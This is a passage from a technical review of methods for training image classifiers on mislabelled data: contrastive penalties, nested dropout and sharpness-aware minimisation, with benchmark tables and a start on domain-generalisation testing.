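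| Loss | Symmetric 60%, best epoch | Symmetric 60%, last epoch | Symmetric 80%, best epoch | Symmetric 80%, last epoch | Asymmetric 40%, best epoch | Asymmetric 40%, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 61.3 → 69.0 | 32.8 → 65.1 | 38.5 → 61.9 | 15.1 → 56.8 | 67.3 → 73.4 | 56.6 → 58.5 |
| GCE | 72.6 → 72.6 | 62.8 → 68.4 | 40.7 → 63.6 | 20.5 → 63.1 | 69.2 → 69.8 | 53.2 → 61.3 |
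| Forward correction | 66.0 → 68.7 | 60.1 → 65.9 | 40.1 → 60.9 | 26.7 → 59.9 | 68.6 → 75.6 | 58.0 → 67.7 |
| HOC | 62.5 → 70.1 | 46.2 → 66.9 | 39.6 → 60.9 | 16.9 → 34.9 | 85.9 → 83.5 | 78.9 → 82.6 |
| Peer loss | 77.5 → 77.6 | 76.1 → 73.3 | 15.6 → 61.6 | 10.0 → 53.5 | 84.5 → 81.6 | 68.9 → 75.4 |

For cross-entropy at 60% symmetric noise, the gain is 32 points at the last epoch but only 8 at the best one, so most of the gain comes from protection against training for too long, as with DivideMix on the tissue pictures. At 80% noise, the gain at the best epoch is 23 points, so the method also improves what the network learns before it memorises wrong labels. Under asymmetric noise, cross-entropy with the method still falls 15 points from its peak, which fits the formula's prediction about similar classes, and the method lowers the peak scores of HOC and peer loss by two to three points.

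The method uses both InfoNCE and the distance penalty, so comparing it with plain cross-entropy does not separate their effects. Self-supervised training with InfoNCE could account for part of the gain even if nothing tied the network's scores to the distances.

Cheng and colleagues present the method as a compromise between training only a linear layer on top of a frozen self-supervised encoder and training both on the noisy labels. In their experiments, freezing the encoder was better at high rates of symmetric noise but worse at low rates and under asymmetric and instance-dependent noise. Their theory partly explains this. A frozen encoder limits what the classifier can fit, which lowers accuracy when the labels are clean but raises it once symmetric noise passes some threshold. The argument compares upper bounds on the error, so it shows that such a reversal is plausible but not at what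 noise rate it occurs.

### Contrastive pre-training

Self-supervised features can also help without any penalty. In *Contrastive Learning Improves Model Robustness Under Label Noise* (2021), Ghosh and Lan first train a ResNet-50 on the classification task's images, without labels, using SimCLR, a contrastive method whose loss closely resembles InfoNCE. They then attach a new final layer and train the whole network on the noisy labels.

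On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy after this contrastive pre-training was 93.3% accurate at 20% symmetric noise, 88.8% at 80% and 82.9% at 90%. Ghosh and Lan draw replacement labels from all ten classes, so at 90% noise, 81% of the labels were wrong. Published results for a smaller network without pre-training were 86.8%, 62.9% and 42.7%. The networks differ, so the comparison is only a rough one. But the same ResNet-50 pre-trained on small ImageNet images reached only 62.7% at 90% noise, so the contrastive features improved accuracy beyond what a larger network and ImageNet pre-training achieved.

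DivideMix, without pre-training, was still ahead at 80% noise (93.2% accuracy) but fell behind at 90% (76.0%). Asymmetric noise was harder. On CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise, cross-entropy after contrastive pre-training reached 54.3%, compared with 73.7% for the early-learning method of Liu and colleagues, trained from random initialisation.

Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, explain the resistance through the singular values of the features. Suppose one freezes the encoder, stacks the features of all $n$ training pictures into a matrix $F$, and fits a linear layer to the noisy labels $\tilde Y$ by least squares with a penalty $\beta$ on large weights. The fitted predictions are

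$$F\hat W = \sum_i \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+\beta}\; u_i u_i^{\top}\,\tilde Y$$

where each $u_i$ is a pattern across the training pictures and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is its strength in the features. The linear layer reproduces strong patterns in the labels almost fully and weak ones hardly at all.

Xue and colleagues prove that ideal contrastive features have one strong pattern for each *subclass*, a group of pictures that look alike, such as the mallards among the waterbirds, and that all other patterns are weak. True labels are constant within a subclass, so the strong patterns contain them. Random errors spread evenly over all $n$ patterns, so only a share $\bar K/n$ of the errors falls on the $\bar K$ strong patterns. With 50,000 pictures and 100 subclasses, that share is 0.2%. Some later methods penalise singular values directly to obtain a similar structure.

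The proof also yields a limit on the noise. The linear layer recovers the true label of every training picture as long as the share of wrong labels $\alpha$ satisfies

$$\alpha < \frac{1}{1 + r\,c} - \text{a small term}$$

Here $r$ is the size of the largest subclass divided by the size of the smallest, and $c$ is the largest share of any subclass's mislabelled pictures that have the same wrong label. Ignoring the small term, the limit is 90% wrong labels for ten classes with symmetric noise and equal subclasses. If the largest subclass has five times as many pictures as the smallest, the limit drops to 64%. If all mistakes in a subclass go to one other class, the limit is 50% even with equal subclasses.

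The theorem requires that random cropping and recolouring never turn a picture from one subclass into one that could have come from another, and that contrastive training reaches its optimum. In practice, these conditions hold only roughly, and less well when there are many subclasses. This may be why linear layers on contrastive features did worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 at the same noise rate.

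The guarantee no longer holds once the encoder can change. For this case, Xue and colleagues studied the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, which governs the early steps of training much as $F$ governs the linear layer. Pre-training hardly improved the match between the Jacobian's strong patterns and the true labels, but it greatly shrank the weak patterns through which a network fits individual wrong labels. With 80% of labels flipped on CIFAR-10, the pre-trained network took much longer to fit the wrong labels than one with random initial weights.

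This delay helps other methods that work early in training. At 80% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, pre-training raised mixup's accuracy from 40.7% to 74.8% and the early-learning method's from 69.5% to 77.7%. At 20% and 50% noise, the two methods gained between 0.1 and 1.4 points. The network also mattered. With a pre-trained ResNet-34, which has 46 times as many parameters as the ResNet-32 in the main experiments, mixup reached 90.8% at 80% noise.

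### A contrastive penalty during training

Pre-training does not constrain the features once the network begins to fit the noisy labels. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *On Learning Contrastive Representations for Learning with Noisy Labels*, therefore add a contrastive penalty to the cross-entropy loss throughout training. The penalty pulls together the features of images that seem to belong to the same class.

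Wrong labels make it hard to choose the pairs. Yi and colleagues use the network's predicted probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$ instead. The product $p_i^{\top}p_j$ is large only when the network confidently assigns both pictures to the same class, and the penalty applies when it exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two pictures' features after small additional networks, two possible penalties are

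$$-\,s_{ij}\;\mathbb{1}\{p_i^{\top}p_j \ge \tau\} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log(1-s_{ij})\;\mathbb{1}\{p_i^{\top}p_j \ge \tau\}$$

Both penalties are lowest when $s_{ij}=1$, but their gradients vary differently with $s_{ij}$. Without the additional networks, the gradient on a feature vector is proportional to $\sqrt{1-s_{ij}^2}$ for the simple penalty and to $\sqrt{(1+s_{ij})/(1-s_{ij})}$ for the logarithmic one. (Yi and colleagues print slightly different expressions with the same trend.) Two ducks that the network already represents alike might have $s_{ij}=0.9$, while a duck and a sparrow mislabelled as a duck might have $s_{ij}=0$. The simple penalty gives relative gradients of 0.44 for the two ducks and 1 for the duck and sparrow, so wrong pairs come to dominate once the correct ones are aligned. The logarithmic penalty gives 4.4 and 1, so correct pairs still dominate.

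The early-learning penalty of Liu and colleagues has the same logarithmic form, $\log(1-p_i^{\top}t_i)$, where $p_i$ is the network's current prediction for a picture and $t_i$ is a running average of its earlier predictions for that picture. Yi and colleagues in effect apply this form to the features of two pictures. Both methods depend on the network being mostly right before it starts to memorise the wrong labels.

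An ablation on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise shows how much the form of the penalty matters. The figures are best-epoch accuracies in per cent.

| Training | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 88.5 | 82.7 | 76.3 | 59.3 | 39.4 |
| With the simple penalty | 86.1 | 82.3 | 74.4 | 54.8 | 41.0 |
| With the logarithmic penalty | 93.1 | 92.2 | 87.3 | 83.7 | 81.7 |

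At noise levels up to 80%, the simple penalty performed slightly worse than no penalty, so pulling similar pictures together is not enough by itself. The result also makes it unlikely that the contrastive penalty's gain comes from the strong crops and colour changes used with it.

Under 40% asymmetric noise, the logarithmic penalty raised accuracy from 83.2% to 89.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.5% to 54.5% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100 with 60% symmetric noise, it only matched another robust method, the loss that adds a reversed cross-entropy, at 54.2%. The penalty can also be combined with such losses. Adding it to GCE raised accuracy from 70.6% to 90.3% on CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise. All these scores come from the best epoch, so they do not show whether the penalty prevents memorisation at the end of training.

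Yi and colleagues also prove that ideal contrastive features keep nearly all the information about true labels and lose some of the information about wrong ones. The proof assumes that pictures of a class share what identifies their true class but not what could explain their wrong labels. In their example, a network trained on noisy labels relied on window bars in one picture of a cat mislabelled as a dog, and on the floor and wall in another. Their experiment on memorisation supports the idea only for ideal features, because they learned the features from clean labels and used noisy labels only to train the linear layer on top.

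Human mistakes can violate this assumption. If annotators label most pictures of grebes at dusk as mergansers, the mislabelled pictures resemble one another, and features that group them tightly make the mistake easier to learn. The linear layer that Xue and colleagues analyse would have the same problem, because the dusk pictures would form a subclass whose most common label is wrong.

### Nested dropout

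Memorising many separate mistakes should take more features than learning a few shared rules. *Nested dropout* exploits this by making later features unreliable. Chen, Shen and colleagues, in *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise* (2021), apply it to wrong labels. At each training step, the method draws a number $k$ and sets all but the first $k$ of the $K$ features to zero:

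$$z = (\phi_1,\dots,\phi_k,0,\dots,0), \qquad \Pr(k) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{k^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Nested dropout always keeps the first feature. With $\sigma = 50$, it keeps the hundredth in only about 5% of training steps, so the network has to put the information that helps most often into the early features. Ordinary dropout doesn't order features this way. Nested dropout, too, constrains the features rather than adding a penalty to the loss. After training, a validation set determines how many features to keep.

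In a small regression example of the intended effect, Chen and colleagues trained a network on 64 noisy points scattered around a straight line. Predictions from the first feature or the first ten stayed close to the line, while predictions from the first hundred followed the noise.

In an extension, *Compressing Features for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2022) explain this by treating the network as an ensemble of smaller networks, one for each set of features that dropout can leave in place. The training loss then splits into a bias term, which measures how far the ensemble's average prediction is from the noisy labels, and a variance term, which measures how much its members' predictions differ. A network without dropout has no variance term, so training can minimise the loss just by fitting the noisy labels.

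The reported results combine nested dropout with co-teaching. Chen and colleagues train the two networks separately before the exchange of low-loss pictures begins, and average their predictions at the end. Their 2021 ablation on ANIMAL-10N separates the two parts:

| ANIMAL-10N accuracy | Without co-teaching | With co-teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 79.4% | 82.2% |
| Nested dropout | 81.3% | 84.1% |

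Compression adds 1.9 points in both columns, and co-teaching adds 2.8 points in both rows, so compression accounts for about two fifths of the total 4.7-point gain. The estimate of compression's gain in the right-hand column is uncertain, because the accuracy of cross-entropy with co-teaching had a standard deviation of 1.1 points over three runs.

Much of the co-teaching gain comes from averaging rather than from selecting pictures. In the 2022 paper, Chen and colleagues report 83.3% for settings where they attribute the improvement over a single network to averaging alone, so exchanging low-loss pictures accounts for less than a point of the gain.

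The order of the features seems to matter little on this dataset. Ordinary dropout reached 81.6% accuracy alone and 84.5% with co-teaching, slightly more than nested dropout. Nested dropout compresses much further, and its best networks used between 13 and 21 of 4,096 features. It was also less sensitive to its setting, whereas ordinary dropout failed to train at rates of 50% or more.

The 2022 results on synthetic noise are weaker evidence about compression, because the first stage also used mixup. On CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, nested dropout with co-teaching reached 95.3%, 91.9% and 78.8% at noise rates of 20%, 50% and 80%, while published results for mixup alone were 95.6%, 87.1% and 71.6%. The difference at 80% combines the effects of compression, the exchange of pictures and the averaging of two networks. The large gain from adding contrastive pre-training to mixup also started from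 a low baseline, since mixup alone reached only 40.7% in the experiments of Xue and colleagues, who used a different network, compared with the 71.6% above.

### Penalties on outputs and a robust loss from 2026

*Consistency regularisation* uses altered copies of a picture, as contrastive learning does, but compares predictions instead of features. A typical penalty is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(f(x_i),\, f(\text{aug}(x_i))\big)$$

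where $\text{aug}(x_i)$ is a randomly altered copy and $D$ measures the difference between two sets of class probabilities. It discourages a network from recognising a mislabelled duck by a detail that disappears when the picture is cropped. But a network that calls every version of the duck a landbird pays no penalty, so the method needs some other protection from the wrong label. DivideMix provides it by setting suspicious labels aside.

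Few methods outperform this combination on synthetic noise. At 80% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, DivideMix reached 93.2% accuracy, compared with 83.7% for the contrastive penalty with cross-entropy, though at 90% noise the contrastive penalty led by 81.7% to 76.0%. These figures come from separate papers and compare whole systems, so they cannot show whether consistency in outputs works better than similarity in features. Sharpness-aware minimisation instead changes how training updates the weights.

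A robust loss needs neither altered copies nor a second branch. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, construct one by subtracting from any loss its average over all $C$ possible labels. What remains always adds up to zero over the labels, which is the property that protects the mean absolute error from symmetric noise. Applied to cross-entropy, the subtraction leaves a linear function of the class scores $z$. Their loss $\alpha$-MAE mixes this with the mean absolute error:

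$$(1-\alpha)\Big(-z_y + \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k} z_k\Big) + \alpha\, C\,(1-p_y)$$

The linear part prevents the vanishing gradient that makes the mean absolute error learn poorly on data with many classes. On CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, $\alpha$-MAE reached 65.9% accuracy, compared with 7.3% for the mean absolute error and 47.8% for cross-entropy. The theoretical protection of $\alpha$-MAE covers symmetric noise, and at 40% asymmetric noise it was less accurate than cross-entropy (42.0% against 45.5%).

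Those results changed with the learning-rate schedule. When Lemire Paquin and colleagues kept the learning rate constant until near the end of training, $\alpha$-MAE rose to 65.0% under the same asymmetric noise and cross-entropy rose to 49.1%. The 23-point gain for $\alpha$-MAE is larger than most of the differences between methods in this section, which is a reason to compare feature regularisers with simple baselines that have had the same tuning.

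### Gains on real mistakes

All three approaches have some support from data with real label noise. The middle column of the next table gives the accuracy of similar training without the approach. The text below notes any other differences in training.

| Dataset and addition | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, worst labels: structural regularisation | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-100N: structural regularisation | 55.5% | 60.8% |
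| ANIMAL-10N: contrastive penalty | 83.2% | 86.7% |
| ANIMAL-10N: nested dropout | 79.4% | 81.3% |
| Mini WebVision: contrastive pre-training, with mixup | 71.4% | 76.3% |
| Mini WebVision: contrastive pre-training, with the early-learning method | 76.3% | 79.5% |
| Clothing1M: contrastive penalty | 70.9% | 72.7% |
| Clothing1M, balanced classes: structural regularisation | 73.0% | 73.5% |

Mini WebVision is a subset of WebVision with 66,000 pictures in 50 classes. The gains on these datasets are smaller than the very large ones at 80% and 90% noise, partly because fewer of the labels are wrong. The noise rate does not fully explain the difference, however. The contrastive penalty gained 9.4 points over cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, but 1.8 points on Clothing1M, where the estimated noise rate is about the same.

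The strongest result on real label noise is structural regularisation's 11-point gain on CIFAR-10N. Cheng and colleagues also found that it beat the early-learning method, the best of the other methods they list, by five points on these labels. $\alpha$-MAE reached 81.3% in the 2026 experiments, but with a small eight-layer network. On CIFAR-100N the gap was narrower, at 60.8% for structural regularisation and 59.4% for $\alpha$-MAE. Lemire Paquin and colleagues compared their losses only with other losses, so these figures don't come from a direct comparison of the two methods. The evidence that structural regularisation improves robust losses, and that the contrastive penalty improves GCE, comes from CIFAR-10 with synthetic noise.

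The two ANIMAL-10N results depend heavily on the baseline. Yi and colleagues' cross-entropy baseline scored 83.2%, higher than the 81.3% Chen and colleagues got with nested dropout. Yi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and reported the best epoch, while Chen and colleagues trained VGG-19, an older type of network, without data augmentation.

Results on Clothing1M need careful comparison because many methods balance the classes before training. Ghosh and Lan report 73.3% for cross-entropy after contrastive pre-training, against a published 68.9% after ImageNet pre-training, but their own training drew equal numbers of pictures from each class. Cheng and colleagues tested balancing separately and found that cross-entropy, starting from contrastive features, reached 70.9% with the original class proportions and 73.0% with balanced ones. Structural regularisation then added half a point. Balancing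 may therefore explain nearly half of Ghosh and Lan's improvement. It may also explain much of nested dropout's four-point lead over cross-entropy (73.2% against 69.2%), since Chen and colleagues trained on a balanced subset with mixup and took the cross-entropy figure from an earlier paper.

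## Why does sharpness-aware training help with wrong labels?

*Sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM) changes how training updates the weights, without adding a penalty on features. It was designed mainly to raise accuracy on correctly labelled data, but its largest gains came with wrong labels. One explanation is that the update shrinks the features as a side effect.

### The two-step update

Ordinary training uses *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of pictures and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, put another step first. SAM moves the weights $w$ a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss $L$ fastest, and computes the gradient again at that point. It then goes back to the original weights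 and descends using the new gradient:

$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w+\epsilon)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Each update needs two gradient computations, so an epoch takes about twice as much work as with SGD.

The aim was to end training in a *flat minimum*, a place where the training loss is low and stays low when the weights change a little. The update approximately minimises the highest loss within distance $\rho$ of the current weights, which has two parts:

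$$\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon) \;=\; L(w) + \Big[\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon) - L(w)\Big]$$

Sharpness is how much the training loss can rise when the weights change slightly. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network to keep the highest loss near its current weights low. Foret and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the loss on new data is at most this highest nearby training loss plus a term that grows with the size of the weights. SAM also led to a flatter solution in the network they examined on CIFAR-10, where the largest curvature of the loss (the top eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives) was about 24 after ordinary training and 1 after SAM. They reasoned that SAM might also help with wrong labels, since these distort the training loss and SAM favours weights that tolerate small disturbances. Methods for domain shift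 such as SAGM also build on SAM.

### Results on noisy CIFAR-10

To test the idea, Foret and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 with randomly flipped labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the clean test set. The last three rows are published results for methods designed to handle wrong labels. MentorNet, the forerunner of MentorMix, uses a second network to weight each training example.

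| Method | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 84.8 | 68.8 | 48.2 | 26.2 |
| SAM | 95.1 | 93.4 | 90.5 | 77.9 |
| SAM, then retraining on predicted labels | 95.4 | 94.2 | 91.8 | 79.9 |
| Mixup | 93.0 | 90.0 | 83.8 | 70.2 |
| GCE | 89.7 | 87.6 | 82.7 | 67.9 |
| MentorNet | 92.0 | 91.2 | 74.2 | 60.0 |
| MentorMix | 95.6 | 94.2 | 91.3 | 81.0 |

SAM beat every published method in the comparison except MentorMix. Training a new network with SAM on the labels that the first network predicted brought the result to within about a point of MentorMix at every noise rate.

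SAM's lead over SGD grows from 10 points at 20% noise to 52 points at 80%, but its size depends heavily on the set-up. *SAMPa* (2024), which proposes a parallel version of SAM, reports a similar experiment with the same type of network. In that experiment, SGD reached 76.3% at 60% noise, compared with 48.2% in the first study, and SAM led by about 3.5 to 7.5 points at all four noise rates. The two studies may have measured accuracy at different epochs, a choice that made a large difference for cross-entropy in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

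SAM itself did worse in the later study, scoring 48.0% at 80% noise compared with 77.9% in Foret and colleagues' study, and a different epoch would not explain this gap. One possible reason is that Foret and colleagues split each batch across several processors and computed a separate uphill step on each part. They found that smaller parts tended to give better accuracy.

### Accuracy peaks before training converges

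Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why Is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, argue that flatness at the end of training cannot be the reason for SAM's success. They study the version that computes a separate uphill step for each picture. With 30% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, its best test accuracy was 17 points above SGD's. Test accuracy peaked midway through training, long before the loss converged, and then fell. The network had not yet reached a minimum at that peak, so the shape of the minimum it was heading towards cannot explain the peak accuracy. In a linear model, they also found that SAM with one shared and very long uphill step ended training in a flatter place but was less accurate.

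This argument leaves open whether curvature matters earlier in training. In *A Universal Class of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms*, Tahmasebi, Soleymani and colleagues (2024) penalised curvature more directly, by adding up the squared eigenvalues of the second-derivative matrix. With 20% of labels wrong, final accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 82.8% for SGD, 85.4% for SAM and 87.6% for the curvature penalty. On CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the penalty also beat SGD but was slightly less accurate than SAM. Reducing curvature may therefore help. But the penalty also uses gradients at shifted weights, so it could have the same side effects as SAM, and higher final accuracy could come from better learning, protection against training for too long, or both.

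### The logit effect and the Jacobian effect

Baek and colleagues look instead at how SAM changes the contribution of each picture. Take two classes with labels $t = \pm 1$, and a network whose output $f(x)$ is positive for one class and negative for the other. The downhill direction for one picture is then a product of two factors:

$$-\nabla_w \ell \;=\; \underbrace{t\,\sigma(-t f(x))}_{\text{logit term}}\;\underbrace{\nabla_w f(x)}_{\text{Jacobian}}, \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

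The size of the logit term, $p_i - \tilde y_i$, is the probability the network gives to the class not on the label, so mislabelled examples can dominate training once the network has learned the correctly labelled ones. The Jacobian describes how the output responds to each weight. SAM computes both factors of the gradient at the shifted weights, so it can change either.

In a linear model, $f(x) = \langle w, x\rangle$ and the Jacobian is simply $x$, whatever the weights. Only the logit term can change. The uphill step lowers the margin $m = t f(x)$ by $C = \rho\lVert x\rVert$, so SAM multiplies the picture's gradient by

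$$\frac{\sigma(-m+C)}{\sigma(-m)} = \frac{1+e^{m}}{1+e^{m-C}}$$

This factor grows with $m$, so it is largest for pictures whose labels the model already predicts confidently. With $C = 1$, SAM multiplies the gradient of a correctly labelled duck at $m = 3$ by 2.5, but that of a mislabelled duck at $m = -3$ by only 1.03. The correctly labelled majority therefore contributes most of the gradient for longer during training. On artificial data with 40% wrong labels, the linear model's peak accuracy rose steadily with $\rho$.

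SAM also up-weights clean examples in deep networks, but this contributes little to its accuracy gain there. Baek and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with two partial versions of SAM, one that computed only the logit term at the shifted weights and one that computed only the Jacobian there. The best test accuracy was 52.5% for SGD, 54.1% for the logit version, 69.2% for the Jacobian version and 69.5% for full SAM. The Jacobian version also kept most of SAM's gain in two-layer networks.

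The result contradicts an earlier analysis by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who attributed SAM's robustness in neural networks to the logit term. The evidence is strong at the value of $\rho$ that worked best for full SAM, but the logit version might do better with a larger $\rho$. *SASSHA* (2025), which proposes an optimiser that beat SAM on CIFAR-100 with wrong labels, still uses the older explanation that SAM is robust because it gives more weight to clean data.

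### The implicit penalty

A network with two linear layers shows how a change in the Jacobian can act as a penalty. Let $z = Wx$ be the features and $f(x) = \langle v, z\rangle$ the output. The gradient of $f$ is $v x^{\top}$ with respect to $W$ and $z$ with respect to $v$. The uphill step for a picture with label $t$ is therefore

$$\epsilon_W = -\frac{\rho\, t}{J}\, v x^{\top}, \qquad \epsilon_v = -\frac{\rho\, t}{J}\, z, \qquad J = \sqrt{\lVert z\rVert^2 + \lVert x\rVert^2\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

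At the shifted weights, the gradient of $f$ becomes $(v+\epsilon_v)x^{\top}$ for the first layer and $(W+\epsilon_W)x$ for the second. Multiplying these by the unchanged logit term, and using $t^2 = 1$, gives the update directions of the Jacobian version:

$$\Delta W \propto \sigma(-tf)\Big[t\,v x^{\top} - \frac{\rho}{J}\, z x^{\top}\Big], \qquad \Delta v \propto \sigma(-tf)\Big[t\,z - \frac{\rho\lVert x\rVert^2}{J}\, v\Big]$$

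The first term in each bracket is ordinary SGD. The second is what a penalty on size would add, because $z x^{\top}$ is the gradient of $\tfrac12\lVert z\rVert^2$ with respect to $W$, and $v$ is the gradient of $\tfrac12\lVert v\rVert^2$. SAM therefore shrinks both the features and the final-layer weights. The factor $\sigma(-tf)$ makes this effect strongest for pictures whose labels the network does not predict, which include most of the mislabelled ones until the network memorises them. Baek and colleagues found that the final features and final-layer weights became much smaller in a ResNet-18 trained with SAM.

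Small features and small final weights keep the class scores close together, which stops the loss on correctly labelled pictures from vanishing. Suppose there are ten classes and no two scores can differ by more than 3. Even for an easily recognised duck, the network must leave at least 31% of the probability on the wrong classes. If the scores can differ by 10, it can reduce this to 0.04%. When the scores are close together, correctly labelled ducks continue to influence training after the network has learned them. Baek and colleagues suggest that this is how the Jacobian effect indirectly produces the balance that the logit effect produces directly in linear models.

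They then dropped SAM and trained with SGD on an objective that contains the two penalties explicitly:

$$L(w) + \gamma_z\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert z_i\rVert + \gamma_v\lVert v\rVert^2$$

where $z_i$ is the feature vector of picture $i$, and $\gamma_z$ and $\gamma_v$ set the strength of the penalties. This reached 60.8%, which recovers 8.3 of SAM's 17 points. With correct labels, SAM led SGD by 8 points and the penalties added only about 1. The part of SAM's gain that the penalties miss under noise is thus about as large as its gain without noise. If the two gains simply add up, though they need not, the penalties account for most of what SAM contributes against wrong labels in particular.

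### Is SAM a feature regulariser?

SAM is designed to act on the weights, but it also works partly as a feature regulariser, because about half of its gain can be recovered by combining a feature penalty of the form $\lambda\,\Omega(\phi(x_1),\dots,\phi(x_N))$ with a penalty on the final weights. It is unclear how much the feature penalty would achieve alone, since the reported score is for both together. A penalty that copied SAM more closely, by acting on every layer or by acting most strongly on badly fitted pictures, might recover more.

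SAM also compresses the features, as nested dropout does. Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, counted how many principal components of the features cover 99% of their variance. In the last block of one vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the count was 680 after standard training and 617 after SAM. But increasing $\rho$ kept lowering the count even after test error had begun to rise, and imposing low-rank features directly did not improve accuracy on natural data. Compression therefore seems more like a by-product of SAM than the source of its general gains, though it could still contribute when labels are wrong.

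Theory for another type of network supports the Jacobian account. In *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) analyse a two-layer convolutional network with fixed final weights. Each picture has one patch that identifies its class, and the other patches contain only noise. When a unit starts to respond to the noise in a training picture, SAM's uphill step switches the unit off for that picture, so the update does not strengthen the response. The Jacobian depends on which units are on, and because the final weights are fixed, the protection has to come from the features. However, the theorem allows only a small share of flipped labels, and the simulations on artificial data have none.

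*On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) reports that under SAM the first-layer weights of a two-layer linear network shrink and then align with the true solution. The shrinkage fits the implicit penalty, since smaller first-layer weights mean smaller features. The paper's result does not test robustness to wrong labels, because "label noise SGD" is a training method that perturbs labels on purpose.

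Luong, Nguyen and Tran (2024), in *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting*, offer an explanation based on individual weights. Once a network has learned the correct labels, correctly labelled and mislabelled images of ducks produce opposing gradients on some weights, and the gradients from the mislabelled images are larger. SAM increases the smaller gradients by more, so the net update moves those weights less towards the wrong label. They prove this for linear models, where it is another consequence of the logit effect.

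Luong and colleagues compared SAM's gradient with SGD's for each weight in deep networks, using CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric label noise. SAM reduced 35% to 45% of the gradient entries, and late in training these entries pointed in much the same direction as the gradient from the mislabelled images alone. When the researchers reset the reduced entries to their SGD values, the network fitted nearly 80% of the wrong labels by the end of training, compared with about 30% under SAM. Accuracy on the clean training examples stayed about the same.

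This experiment does not show whether the logit or the Jacobian account is right, because resetting an entry undoes both effects at once. Resetting also makes the training steps larger, which may speed up memorisation on its own. Still, shrinking the reduced entries further seems to help. SANER, a variant of SAM that halves them again, raised the best accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 58.7% to 66.7% with 50% instance-dependent noise, and from 62.7% to 64.8% with real label noise.

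The same study found a much smaller advantage for SAM itself. SAM beat SGD by 1.8 to 2.8 points across four networks on CIFAR-100 with 25% or 50% symmetric noise, and by 2.5 points on Mini WebVision. Luong and colleagues and Baek and colleagues both report accuracy at the best epoch, so the choice of epoch does not explain why Baek and colleagues found a 17-point gain on CIFAR-10. But Baek and colleagues trained without random crops or flips and with a constant learning rate, and they replaced the network's usual batch normalisation because it made the per-picture version of SAM unstable. Their evidence for the Jacobian effect therefore comes from a setting where SGD does badly and there is a lot of room for improvement. It is an open question whether the explicit penalties would also recover half of a two-point gain.

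## How is robustness to a new domain measured?

Researchers usually train a network on pictures from several sources and measure its accuracy on pictures from a source it has not seen. The result depends on how the sources differ and on how the researchers choose a model without labels from the new source.

### Leaving out one domain at a time

PACS is a standard dataset for this test, with 9,991 pictures of seven kinds of object, such as dogs, guitars and houses. *Adversarial and Random Transformations for Robust Domain Adaptation and Generalization* lists its four domains as photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. In *leave-one-domain-out testing*, a researcher trains a network on three of the domains and measures its accuracy on the fourth, for example the sketches. The researcher then does the same for each of the other domains, training a new network each time, and the score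 is the average of the four accuracies.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested ERM this way. Its *out-of-domain* (OOD) accuracy was 97.8% on photographs, 88.1% on paintings, 79.1% on sketches and 78.0% on cartoons, averaging 85.7%. Researchers measure *in-domain* (ID) accuracy on pictures set aside from the training domains. Photographs may be the easiest domain partly because the network was pre-trained on ImageNet, which is mostly photographs. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) describes this overlap as a possible leak of test information.

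The next table lists the datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used, with the average OOD accuracy of ERM on each.

| Dataset | Domains | What changes | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 4 | artistic style | 85.7% |
| VLCS | 4 | the photo collection, and so the choice and framing of scenes | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | 4 | style and setting of 65 kinds of everyday object (art, clip art, product pictures, ordinary photographs) | 67.5% |
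| TerraIncognita | 4 | the location of a camera that photographs wild animals | 47.2% |
| DomainNet | 6 | style, from photographs to quick drawings, with 345 classes | 41.2% |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 | the angle of handwritten digits | 98.0% |
| ColoredMNIST | 3 | how well a digit's colour predicts its label | 52.0% |

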